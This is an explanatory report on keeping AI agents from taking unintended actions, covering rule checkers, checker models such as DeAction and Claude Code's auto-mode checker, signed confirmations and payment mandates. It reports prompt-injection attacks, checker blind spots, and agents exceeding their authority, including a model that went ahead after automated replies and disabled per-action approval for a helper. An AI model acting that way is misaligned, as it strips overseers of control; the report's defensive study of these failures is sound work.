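These are good results for a model as old as GPT-4o, but the test may have been easier than real use. Swapping one kind of book for another creates a clear mismatch that a rule can express. An agent's own mistakes may be subtler, such as cancelling something instead of pausing it. The researchers also didn't have the commercial apps' source code, so they annotated the screens by hand, which gave VeriSafe Agent carefully prepared descriptions of every app it checked.

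Two parts of the design are less strict than the logic suggests. The agent decides which actions to mark as critical, so if it fails to mark a payment, it gets a warning that it can override. The system also treats two pieces of text as equal if a language model rates them as similar enough. This lets it match "Jan 01" with "January 1st", but it could also let through a payment to the wrong person if the names are similar.

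### What the proofs assume

If a language model writes the rules, the checker will enforce the mistaken rules as strictly as the correct ones. In the tests by Gathani and colleagues, models often left out a limit or misread the user's goal, and a rule with the same omission would allow the wrong action every time. Lee and colleagues repeated the whole process and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy on 50 difficult cases to 96%, or 100% with the stored list. Voting removes random errors but not a misreading that the model repeats on every attempt.

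This problem is worse in a generated panel. VeriSafe Agent starts from the user's own words, but someone who clicks "Pause" is responding to a word that a model chose. If the same model writes the label, the event and the rule, and treats pausing a newspaper as much the same as cancelling it, all three will be consistent and the proof will succeed. It would be safer for people to write the definitions for common actions such as pausing, paying, deleting and sharing. A catalog like A2UI's could attach a definition to each type of button, so that the model chooses the two together instead of inventing the definition.

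Outside services also don't publish formal descriptions of what they do. At best, the newspaper's tool comes with a description in ordinary language, which may be wrong, as it was for some of the tools that Shi and colleagues checked. VeriSafe Agent needs only 5 to 10 lines of code for each state, according to Lee and colleagues, but the app's developer has to be willing to add them. If the result of an action depends on a distant server, the app may not be able to predict it, and VeriSafe Agent can check it only after the action, which is too late for a payment. A proof can establish at most that the click is safe if the newspaper's tool works as described.

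The user model is also a guess. Rushby accepts this, arguing that he aims to find problems, not to prove that there are none. If the design would surprise a plausible user, it needs attention, whether or not any particular pilot thinks like that user. This is a good defense of the method when it finds a problem. If it finds none, the result means only that one guess about users is consistent with one description of the machine.

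For cockpits, Rushby suggests basing the guess on training materials, which a generated panel doesn't have. A host could instead try several user models on each panel. One imaginary user might think a pause lasts a month, another that it lasts until they click "Resume", and a third that they can pause as often as they like. With models as small as Rushby's, this would take about a second. The host could then add the missing fact to the panel whenever one of these users would end up in an error state.

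### A narrow rule for irreversible actions

These objections apply most strongly to a proof that a click does everything the user expects. A more modest rule, which needs fewer assumptions, is that a click may run an irreversible operation only if the button carried the human-written label for that operation. For example, `cancel_subscription` could run only from a button labelled "Cancel subscription". If the user clicks "Pause" and the language model proposes cancelling, the host blocks the cancellation, regardless of why the model proposed it.

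The host is a good place to enforce this, because it displays the button and passes on the request. The code would look up the operation in a list and compare two pieces of text exactly, without using a language model or asking the agent whether the action is critical. The proof would need to show that every request goes through this code, which is a realistic goal for a small program. It would still assume that the list is correct and that people understand the words "Cancel subscription". The host can treat any operation missing from the list as irreversible until someone has reviewed it.

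The rule doesn't prevent many kinds of error. It wouldn't stop the translator from pausing cloud storage instead of the newspaper, though the user can reverse that. It also wouldn't help if the newspaper's own `pause_subscription` tool secretly cancelled the subscription. Computer-use agents are harder to cover because a click on a website has no operation name attached. The host might have to block them from account pages.

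False alarms should be less of a problem with the narrow rule than with a full set of rules. Lee and colleagues warn that one incorrect condition could make VeriSafe Agent halt a task that would otherwise succeed. The narrow rule lets ordinary clicks through once someone has reviewed the operations behind them, and a user who really wants to cancel the newspaper can still do so on its website.

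## Using a second model to check each action

A second language model, the checker, can look for errors that a rule about irreversible operations misses, such as pausing the wrong subscription, without anyone writing a rule for each. Before an operation runs, the checker receives the user's request, the history so far, the current screen and the proposed action, and judges whether the action serves the request. Unlike a rule, it may judge the same action differently from one run to the next, so its usefulness depends on how often it is right.

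### How DeAction works

Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe DeAction, a checker for computer-use agents, in *When Actions Go Off-Task*. They call an action aligned if it meets three conditions: the agent takes it to carry out the user's instruction and not someone else's, it has no unauthorized or undesired consequences, and it plausibly contributes to the task, directly or indirectly. An aligned action may still be slow or even fail.

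DeAction works in three steps:

1. In a quick check, a model decides whether the action is an obvious part of the task, such as opening the email app to send an email. If so, the action runs.
2. Otherwise, a model does a fuller analysis. It looks for deceptive instructions on the screen, works out what the click or keystroke does, predicts the consequences and compares them with the user's goal.
3. If the action fails this analysis, DeAction sends its reasons to the agent, which proposes another action. In the tests, this could happen up to three times.

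DeAction doesn't read the agent's own reasoning. To save time, it also replaces the screenshots of earlier steps with short written summaries.

Predicting an action's consequences is difficult. In one failure that Ning and colleagues examined, DeAction predicted that a toolbar click would change formatting, but the click opened the print dialog. In another, it misidentified a menu as the one next to it and flagged a correct click. In the newspaper example, DeAction would have to predict a £14 fee that the tool's description may not mention. Software could find the fee by reading the account afterwards, but the subscription would already be closed.

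### Results on MisActBench

To test DeAction, Ning and colleagues built MisActBench, a set of 2,264 steps taken by computer-use agents. Human annotators labelled 1,000 of them as misaligned. In 562 of these, the agent was following instructions that an attacker had planted on the screen (prompt injection). Another 210 were harmful mistakes made without an attack, and 228 were harmless but irrelevant to the task.

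The researchers compared DeAction with two earlier checkers. Task Shield breaks the task and the agent's actions into small instructions and compares them in pairs. InferAct works out which task the agent seems to be doing and compares it with the one the user requested. The table gives the results with GPT-5.1 Thinking, which OpenAI has since superseded. Precision is the share of flagged actions that were misaligned, and recall is the share of misaligned actions the checker flagged. The last column is calculated from precision, recall, and the numbers of aligned and misaligned steps.

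| Checker | Precision | Recall | Good actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeAction | 89.9% | 76.8% | 6.8% |
| Task Shield | 61.3% | 73.6% | 37% |
| InferAct | 56.0% | 70.1% | 44% |

DeAction's main advantage is far fewer false alarms. The comparison may be a little unfair to the other two, because Ning and colleagues had to adapt them to screenshots and used only part of Task Shield.

DeAction was best at detecting planted instructions, with a recall of about 90%. Its recall was about 74% for harmful mistakes, the category that would include cancelling the newspaper.

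The researchers also ran DeAction with live agents, using the faster GPT-5.1 Instant. On 50 tasks with planted instructions, DeAction cut the attack success rate against three agents from 32–60% to 2–6%. It made much less difference on ordinary desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. One agent's success rate rose from 26.0% to 30.7%, another's fell from 42.9% to 40.7%, and the third's hardly changed. The figures without DeAction came from a public leaderboard, so small differences may not mean much. The ordinary tasks are the better guide for the subscriptions panel, because nobody is attacking its user.

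The check took an average of 7.2 seconds out of 28.1 seconds per step. That delay matters little when an agent is working in the background, but someone who has just clicked "Pause" will notice it. The quick check approved 45% of actions on its own, taking 3.2 seconds per action.

### How many alarms would be real

Almost half the steps in MisActBench are misaligned. In ordinary use, errors should be much rarer, so a smaller share of the checker's alarms will be real. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are wrong. With a recall of 76.8%, the checker catches about 77 of them. It also flags 6.8% of the 9,900 correct actions, which adds about 675 false alarms, so only about one alarm in ten is real.

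| Wrong actions in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 768 | 232 | 614 | 56% |
| 100 | 77 | 23 | 676 | 10% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 682 | 1% |

A false alarm in DeAction goes to the agent, not the user, and usually causes only a delay and another attempt. That is tolerable when there are many ways to do a task. But the music subscription's "Pause" button has only one correct operation, and a false alarm about it could lead the translator to choose a wrong one. If the host sent every alarm to the user instead, nine out of ten interruptions would be unnecessary.

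The calculation assumes that the error rates from MisActBench carry over to ordinary use. With GPT-5.1 Instant, the benchmark results imply that DeAction flags about 25% of good actions. On the OSWorld tasks, the same model flagged 15.9% of all steps, including any that were wrong. False alarms were therefore probably less common than on the benchmark, though still frequent.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested DeAction on 324 other actions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy was 58%, compared with 84% on MisActBench, and it labeled only 21% of unsafe actions as unsafe. The drop is smaller than it looks, because *OSGuard* uses three labels (allowed, unrelated and unsafe), and a checker that mistakes an unsafe action for an unrelated one still blocks it. The published precision and recall imply that DeAction blocked about 79% of the bad actions and 10% of the good ones.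 On MisActBench, DeAction with the same model blocked 74% and 8%.

DeAction did worse on tasks to which Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan had added a hazard. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also contains other history that the agent should keep. DeAction correctly labelled 46.5% of actions from such tasks, less than the 53% it would have scored by allowing every action.

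### Checkers in Chrome and Claude Code

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a checker that Google announced for Chrome's browsing agent in December 2025. The critic is a separate model, built with Gemini, that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal, then approves or rejects it. If it rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which can return control to the user after repeated failures.

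The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action. Chrome withholds the unfiltered content of web pages because a page may contain planted instructions. The planning model has to read the page and might follow those instructions, but they can't reach the critic directly. Parker acknowledges that this gives the critic less context, but argues that the critic also has a simpler job.

The design seems to have changed little since then. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes the critic in August 2026 as part of Chrome's auto browse feature, still judging only metadata. By October, Google had made auto browse available to paying subscribers in India, according to *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* (Kanchwala, 2026). Neither of Google's posts gives an error rate, so the calculation above cannot be repeated for Chrome.

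A second model can check the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, so that the agent can't persuade the checker to approve an action, and removes tool results, which may contain planted instructions. As a result, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked up a value or made it up.

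On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the checker blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. If 100 of every 10,000 actions went too far in this way, the checker would catch 83 of them and raise about 40 false alarms, so about two in three alarms would be real. However, 52 is a small sample. The checker also looks only for dangerous actions, so it might well allow one that doesn't serve the request but is easy to reverse, such as pausing cloud storage.

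In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a forced overwrite of the project's history. The checker could likewise mistake a click on "Pause" for consent to cancel.

Anthropic made the checker the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the checker blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a test. After changes to the checker, its miss rate on attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

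### When the instruction is a click

These checkers start from something the user wrote. The user of the subscriptions panel typed a request for help with monthly spending, then clicked a button that a model had labelled. The click is a more specific instruction than the request, but its meaning depends on the model's label.

Suppose the model put "Pause" on the newspaper's button but named the event `cancel_subscription`, and the translator proposes to cancel. The checker's verdict will probably depend on what it receives:

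| What the checker receives | How cancelling looks |
|---|---|
| The typed request for help with monthly spending | Reasonable, since it saves £9 a month |
| A sentence made from the event: "User asked to cancel the newspaper subscription" | Exactly right |
| The panel at the moment of the click | Wrong, since the button was labelled "Pause" |

The checker therefore has to see the screen as the user saw it, in a copy that the host saves at the moment of the click. A current screenshot isn't enough, because if the translator hands the job to a computer-use agent, the screenshot shows the newspaper's website instead of the panel the user clicked. A system like DeAction would then keep only a short summary of the panel, and a summary such as "the user clicked a button in the newspaper's row" leaves out the button's label.

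Claude Code has a similar problem when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its instructions as if a user had written them, so everything looks authorized. Anthropic therefore runs the checker when the first agent delegates the work, while it is still clear that a model chose the instruction. A host could similarly compare each label in a generated panel with its event before displaying the panel.

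Showing the checker the whole panel conflicts with Chrome's reason for withholding web pages, because the panel may contain text from four providers, any of which could plant an instruction in a product name. The host could pass on only the clicked button's label and the provider's name, which would give an attacker less text to use. But then the checker wouldn't see a ticked box that commits the user to another year of the newspaper. For panels that can trigger a payment, the host could run one check with the whole panel and another with just those two fields, and block the operation if either check fails. This would cause more false alarms.

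The checker may also reason backwards from the proposed action. If it is shown the translator's proposal to cancel, it can probably justify cancelling as a kind of pausing. ProvenanceGuard, a checker from *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026), avoids this in its last stage. It first looks for evidence that the tool fits the request, which should stop an agent from sending Daniel $30 when the user asked to request $30 from him. Next it tries to trace the values in the call to the request or to earlier results. Finally, it has a model decide whether the request supports more than one action, without showing that model the proposed action. If the request does support more than one, ProvenanceGuard blocks the action so that the agent can ask the user.

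That last stage works well in the newspaper example. A model given only the user's click on "Pause" and the fact that the newspaper has no pause operation might list cancelling, doing nothing and explaining the problem as possible responses. If it listed several, the cancellation wouldn't run.

She and colleagues tested ProvenanceGuard with 11 models. On 148 faulty runs, most of which began with an incomplete request, it missed 2.1% on average, compared with 44.3% for a model that judged each action in a single pass. On 62 faulty runs of office tasks, it missed 18.7%, compared with 32.4%. It also intervened in 14.5% of 34 runs that contained no error. These rates are for whole runs of about two steps, so they aren't directly comparable with DeAction's.

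### When both models make the same mistake

A checker is useful only if it catches the translator's mistakes, but the two models may misread "Pause" in the same way.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. Here `p1` and `p2` are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and `r` is the correlation between their errors:

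```
both wrong = p1 × p2 + r × √(p1 × (1 − p1)) × √(p2 × (1 − p2))
```

If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 4.2%.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models from five families on simple claims, such as which of two numbers is larger. In one set of tests, which read each model's judgment from its internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the same activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

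This follows from the formula. In the example with 10% error rates, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint error from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving the checker's own error rate, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers the joint error to 2.9%. A developer should therefore choose the more accurate checker over the more different one, unless the difference in accuracy is small. But a more accurate checker may also be less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer.

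Adding more checkers has limited value because their errors overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Using the same model for both jobs creates another problem. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models judge an action more leniently when it appears as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presents it in a new one. Merely telling the model that the action was its own didn't have this effect. A host with only one model should at least start a new conversation for the check.

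Those studies used questions and isolated judgments rather than clicks. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan ran the closest test of an acting model and a checker together, pairing an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a checker based on Gemini 3 Pro. This checker had been the most accurate on isolated actions, at 79.9%. On 45 tasks with added hazards, the agent finished 17 unsafely on its own and 15 with the checker. The checker also halted one task that the agent had previously completed safely. The same hazards seem to have misled both models, even though they came from different companies.

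Some shared errors come from missing information, which a better model can't supply. If neither the translator nor the checker receives the newspaper's terms and conditions, neither can take the £14 into account. Fetching those terms before the check could help this user more than replacing either model.

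## Making a confirmation describe the action that will run

Once the host has fetched the newspaper's terms, it can show them to the user and ask whether to go ahead. But the confirmation won't catch a mistake if the component that made it also writes the question. If a translator selects the cancel action because it treats cancelling as a kind of pausing, it will also produce the question "Pause the newspaper?" When the user says yes, the log will show an approval for a cancellation, although the user was asked only about a pause.

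A useful confirmation has to meet four requirements:

- The host derives the description from the operation that is about to run, not from the user's request or the button's label.
- The description appears on a trusted display, which neither the translator nor the generated screen can alter.
- It includes the consequences the user cares about, such as the £14 fee.
- The approval applies only to that operation, so any later change makes it invalid.

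Let `o` be the operation with all its arguments, and `f` the facts the host has fetched about it, including the fee. Then:

```
description = describe(o, f)
approval    = sign(key, o, f, expiry)
```

The translator doesn't have the key, so it can't produce an approval itself. Before running anything, the host checks that the approval matches the operation, is unused and hasn't expired, and that the facts are still true. If the translator substitutes cloud storage for the newspaper, or the fee rises to £20, the check fails and the host has to ask the user again.

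Standard cryptography handles `sign`. `describe` is the harder part, because a signature can guarantee that an operation hasn't changed but not that its description is correct.

### What you see is what you sign

Cryptographers first met this problem with digital signatures. Software computes a signature from the bits of a document, but the person signing sees only a picture of the document on a screen. In 1998, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen of the security company Cryptomathic named the missing guarantee "what you see is what you sign". The company's *What is WYSIWYS?* explains it as the ability to show that the text on the screen is authentic and that the user can sign it only if nobody has tampered with it.

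A smart card keeps the signing key safe, but it has no screen, so it signs whatever the attached computer sends. In *Providing authentication to messages signed with a smart card in hostile environments*, Stabell-Kulø, Arild and Myrvang (1999) looked for a way to sign when that computer can't be trusted. Because the card had no trusted channel to the user, they needed a separate verification server, a substitution table and a one-time pad, which is a list of random keys for single use.

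In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the slogan "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) "intrinsically wrong" because a signer sees only one possible representation of the bits, never the bits themselves. For example, an XML document may look different under another stylesheet, and a stylesheet could print a clause in white on white. Scheibelhofer's *What You See Is What You Sign* describes a trustworthy display for XML documents that involves signed stylesheets. A host would likewise have to protect its confirmation template, since leaving out the fee would mislead the user as effectively as printing it in white on white.

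### Dynamic linking of payments

European payment law applies the same principle to a payment's amount and payee. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers strong customer authentication, in which a payer proves their identity in two independent ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. Article 5, on dynamic linking, requires the bank to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and the bank may accept it only if it corresponds to the amount and payee the payer agreed to. Any change to either invalidates the code.

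Suppose a tenant approves a payment of €600 to the landlord, and malware then replaces the landlord's account with a thief's. The code no longer matches the payment, so the bank rejects it. If the malware makes the change before the tenant approves, the code will match the thief's account, and the tenant has to notice the wrong name on the display. The display therefore needs as much protection as the code.

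The European Banking Authority (EBA) has clarified that the regulation doesn't prescribe a technical solution and that the code needn't be computed on the payer's device. For a batch of payments, the code has to be specific to the total and to the payees. According to a question submitted to the EBA, a batch might contain thousands of account numbers. Software can link one approval to all of them, but nobody will read them. Similarly, a user can press a button labelled "Pause all four" without checking which four it will pause.

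Dynamic linking works well because nearly everyone who makes a payment cares about the amount and the payee. No similar regulation lists the facts that a confirmation must include when someone cancels a newspaper subscription. Even for payments, the amount and payee don't show what the money buys. A code for £9 to the newspaper would be equally valid for a single month and for the first month of an annual contract.

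### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Three people had approved the transaction that made it possible. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

Bybit kept the money in a wallet that needed several people's signatures, which it managed through a website run by a company called Safe. Each signer also had a hardware wallet, a small device with its own screen that holds a signing key. Sygnia and Verichains, two security firms that Bybit hired, traced what happened:

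1. The attackers took over the computer of a developer at Safe and used it to get into Safe's cloud account.
2. On 19 February, they replaced a script on Safe's website. The new script behaved normally unless someone was using one of the wallets it was looking for.
3. Two days later, Bybit's staff prepared a routine transfer to another of the company's wallets. The website displayed this transfer correctly.
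4. When the signers approved it, the script sent a different transaction to their hardware wallets, and they signed it.
5. That transaction replaced the program controlling Bybit's wallet with one written by the attackers, who then emptied it.
6. About two minutes later, the attackers put a clean script back on the website.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was one of the signers. He wrote that day that all the signers had seen the correct address on a genuine Safe web page, but that the message they signed changed the wallet's program.

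Two of the four requirements were met. Safe's website couldn't alter what the hardware wallets displayed, and the signatures were valid only for the exact transaction on the devices. But the devices displayed technical data that was hard to interpret, so the signers relied on the website, which was easy to read and under the attackers' control. Having more signers didn't help, because they all looked at the same false description.

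A generated interface can misdescribe an action by accident, as when a model labels a button "Pause" and the translator cancels instead. On a wallet website, someone has to break into the site to make the description differ from the transaction.

### Clear signing

Clear signing means that the signing device itself displays the transaction in terms a person can understand. Ethereum, the network that Bybit's wallet used, has had a partial solution since 2017, a standard called EIP-712. Wallets used to ask people to sign long strings of hexadecimal digits. EIP-712 arranges a message into named, typed fields that a wallet can display one by one. The signature also covers the application's name and address, so nobody can reuse it for another application.

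Safe already used EIP-712 at the time of the theft. The table compares the main fields of an ordinary transfer with those of the transaction that Bybit's signers approved.

| Field | Ordinary transfer | Bybit transaction |
|---|---|---|
| `to` | The recipient's wallet | The attackers' contract |
| `value` | The amount of ether | 0 |
| `data` | Empty | A call to a function named `transfer` |
| `operation` | 0 (a normal call) | 1 (run the contract's code with the wallet's own powers) |

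The 1 in the last row would have alarmed an expert, but most people wouldn't know what it means. If anything, the function's name would have reassured them. The attackers had called it `transfer`, but it overwrote the location of the wallet's program and transferred nothing. A confirmation that relies on a tool's name can fail in the same way.

Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, proposed another standard, ERC-7730, in 2024. Under it, someone writes a file for a particular contract stating each function's purpose, which values to display, how to label them, and how to convert them into readable amounts, dates and names. The wallet uses the file to turn a call into a short description such as "Send 5 USDC to Alice". Because the file is tied to a specific contract address, the attackers couldn't have used a trusted contract's description by copying a function name.

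A similar file for the newspaper might look like this:

```json
{
  "server": "newspaper.example",
  "operation": "cancel_subscription",
  "intent": "Cancel subscription",
  "fields": [
    {"path": "provider", "label": "Subscription"},
    {"path": "terms.rejoin_fee", "label": "Fee to rejoin", "format": "GBP"}
  ]
}
```

The last field goes beyond what ERC-7730 was designed for. ERC-7730 formats the contents of a transaction, with a few additions such as the name of a currency, but doesn't run the transaction to find out what will happen. For instance, it can display the minimum a user will accept in a trade, but not the amount they will get. The newspaper's fee isn't in the call to `cancel_subscription`, so the host would have to fetch it separately.

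Clear signing also requires someone to have written and reviewed the file. When a contract has no file, the wallet can only display raw data, warn the user or refuse to sign. Refusing would have protected Bybit, but it would also block every legitimate contract that doesn't have a file yet.

### Approvals and mandates for agents

In MCP Apps, the host has the exact tool call and can display a confirmation question outside the sandboxed screen. But Salomon and colleagues write only that hosts "can require" approval, so a host that never requires it also complies. Their list of protections doesn't cover what the question should contain.

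Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), a set of guidelines from Amazon Web Services, recommends that a request to use a tool have the tool's name in its title, an explanation of what the tool does, and an optional section with the full arguments. In the newspaper example, the title would be "Allow `cancel_subscription`?" This is a little technical, but it would alert a user who had clicked "Pause" to the mismatch. The explanation is less reliable if the host copies it from the server, since Shi and colleagues found that such descriptions can be wrong.

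The guidelines also let users approve a tool for the rest of the conversation, or permanently. This saves time with a tool that only reads data, but the approval is no longer limited to one specific operation. Someone who permits `cancel_subscription` for the whole chat has also let the translator cancel the music subscription without asking. Cloudscape leaves this option out of its design for a single consequential action. If the action can't be undone, the design also requires the user to type a phrase.

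Models can also keep relying on a permission that nobody meant to be permanent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, describes a test of dots, agents that work continuously on a user's behalf. OpenAI gave them a series of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without the agents being told. When the number of tasks between the first and the last rose from five to ten, the share of runs flagged for moderate violations rose from 8.6% to 19.7%.

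Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed documents called mandates to record what a user has authorized an agent to buy. The version published at that time has three kinds:

- A cart mandate is for a user who is present. The merchant signs the exact contents and price of the basket, and the user then approves them with a signature.
- An intent mandate is for a user who will be away. It sets conditions for a later purchase, such as the permitted merchants and an expiry date.
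- A payment mandate informs the bank and the payment network that an agent was involved, and whether the user was present.

The cart mandate comes close to meeting all four requirements. The merchant provides the terms, so the agent can't get the price wrong, and the user's signature is valid only for that basket. If a newspaper had to sign its terms before a cancellation, the confirmation could take the £14 fee from them.

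The intent mandate is weaker because it includes an ordinary-language description of the user's wishes, which the shopping agent writes and the user confirms. If the agent misunderstood the request, it can write that misunderstanding into the mandate, and the signature will then protect the wrong instruction. The mandate's structured conditions limit the damage. If they name one merchant, for example, software can reject a purchase from any other without interpreting the description.

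### A poor and a good confirmation for "Pause"

The translator has proposed `cancel_subscription` for the newspaper. A poor confirmation would be:

> Pause newspaper?
>
> This will stop your monthly payments.
>
> [Cancel] [OK]

The sentence about payments is true, but the confirmation omits the fee, and its title only repeats the button's label. "Cancel" is also a bad label for a button in a question about subscriptions, because a user who does realize that a cancellation is involved might think this button carries it out.

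A better confirmation would be:

> Cancel your newspaper subscription?
>
> You clicked "Pause", but the newspaper doesn't offer pauses.
>
> If you cancel, your subscription closes today and payments of £9 a month stop. Rejoining costs £14.
>
> Your other subscriptions stay as they are.
>
> [Keep subscription] [Cancel subscription]

The host can assemble this confirmation without any wording from the translator. The title comes from a human-written phrase for `cancel_subscription`. The server's list of tools shows that there is no pause operation, and the host fetches the price and the fee from the newspaper. Unless this is the only operation it will run, the host can't guarantee that the other subscriptions will stay the same. If the host can't find the fee, the confirmation should list the cost of rejoining as unknown, because leaving the line out would suggest that rejoining is free.

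The last button also satisfies the narrow rule for irreversible actions, since people wrote its label for that operation. Cloudscape also recommends against selecting the approving button by default, because a stray press of Enter could then confirm the action. It recommends that a request expire if the user doesn't respond, with a message that nothing happened.

### Putting an operation into words

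Templates work for operations with a few arguments, such as cancelling a subscription. They are harder to write for operations that combine several steps, such as "pause every subscription I haven't used since October, except music". The model may have turned this request into a short program, and the user needs to know what the program does.

*"What It Wants Me To Say"* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for spreadsheets called grounded abstraction matching. A user asks a question about the data in ordinary language, and Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, turns it into a Python program. The system runs the program and translates it back into ordinary language, always using the same kind of phrase for the same kind of code. If this description doesn't match what the user meant, they can edit it and have the system generate the program again.

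For the subscriptions, the description might be:

```
1. Select subscriptions where last used is before 1 October
2. Remove "music" from the selection
3. Pause each selected subscription for 30 days
```

A user who will be home on 20 December can see that the third step is wrong and change "for 30 days" to "until 20 December". With an ordinary confirmation, they could only refuse and guess how to rephrase the request.

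Liu and colleagues tested their method in a think-aloud study with 24 people, each of whom used either the method or general advice on how to phrase a query. The people who saw the method's descriptions gained a better understanding of what the model could do and what kind of language it needed. This is encouraging for users who want to correct a request, but the study was small and wasn't designed to test whether people would stop a harmful action.

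The description has to come from the program alone. A language model that has also been given the user's request might describe what the program was supposed to do instead of what it does. Translating the program systematically avoids this, although the resulting phrases can be stiff. If the host needs a language model to make them readable, it could withhold the request from that model and always display the exact amounts, names and dates next to the model's text.

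### When to ask

A host that asked about every click would make the panel tedious to use, and the clicks themselves already express a choice. When the user clicks "Pause" beside music and the translator proposes `pause_subscription(music)`, a further question adds almost nothing. The host could instead ask in these cases:

- The operation is different from the one that people have attached to the button's label.
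- It spends money, or will make something cost more later.
- It can't be undone.
- It affects someone other than the user.

The first rule catches the newspaper cancellation even if nobody knows about the fee. A program can apply all four rules without a language model if someone has already classified the operations. But fixed rules don't account for context. Deleting a file might be trivial if other copies exist and disastrous otherwise, but a fixed rule treats both deletions alike unless the host checks for copies.

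A model can take context into account, but it may fail to ask for confirmation. Since launching Operator, a computer-use agent, in January 2025, OpenAI has published figures on how often the model asked for confirmation when it should have.

| Model | Release | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | All or general cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (GPT-4o) | January 2025 | – | – | 92% |
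| Operator (o3) | May 2025 | 100% | – | 94% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 100% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 98% | 99% | 93% |

The two figures for Operator come from an addendum on the o3 version (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives 90.8% and 92.1% for the same two models, so the test or the scoring had probably changed within two months. It also describes the agent's 91.0% as an underestimate caused by limitations of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced a new version of the test, so the rows from 2025 and 2026 aren't directly comparable.

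There is no sign of improvement within 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) report small declines for important messages and financial transactions, which may be noise. In the general category, the models still failed to ask for confirmation in 6% or 7% of the cases where they should have. The scores also don't measure whether the models asked unnecessary questions or described the action correctly, so a model that asked "Pause the newspaper?" before cancelling it might well have passed.

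Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into the model. Since then, it has trained models to follow a written policy that they receive with their instructions, so OpenAI can revise the policy quickly and developers can adapt it to their own products. The model still decides whether the policy applies to a particular action.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a measure that counts bad outcomes instead of missed questions. The tests used realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items that made mistakes more likely. Each model did the tasks with and without the written policy.

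| Bad outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped Sol, the older model, a great deal. Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, so most of the improvement seems to come from training. Even with the policy, Sol made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 7.4%, although it had scored 98% for financial confirmations in July. The July test may have contained clearer cases. A model that asks before clear payments can still fail to ask when it doesn't classify an ambiguous action as a payment, or when it wrongly treats the action as already approved by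 the user.

For tool calls, a rule in the host's code avoids this weakness because a listed operation always triggers the confirmation. A computer-use agent's clicks on a website carry no operation name, so the host may have to rely on the model's judgment or make the user supervise. ChatGPT agent launched with a "Watch Mode" that paused it on sensitive sites, such as email and banking, whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation.

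The host also has to enforce the user's answer. In simulated security exercises, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra often asked for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies (27%). In a separate simulation based on past work at OpenAI, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper for fixing code. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the setting that required approval for each action. A host can let a model ask for approval more often than the rules require, but it shouldn't let the model turn off the approval requirement.

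## Whether people notice that a confirmation is wrong

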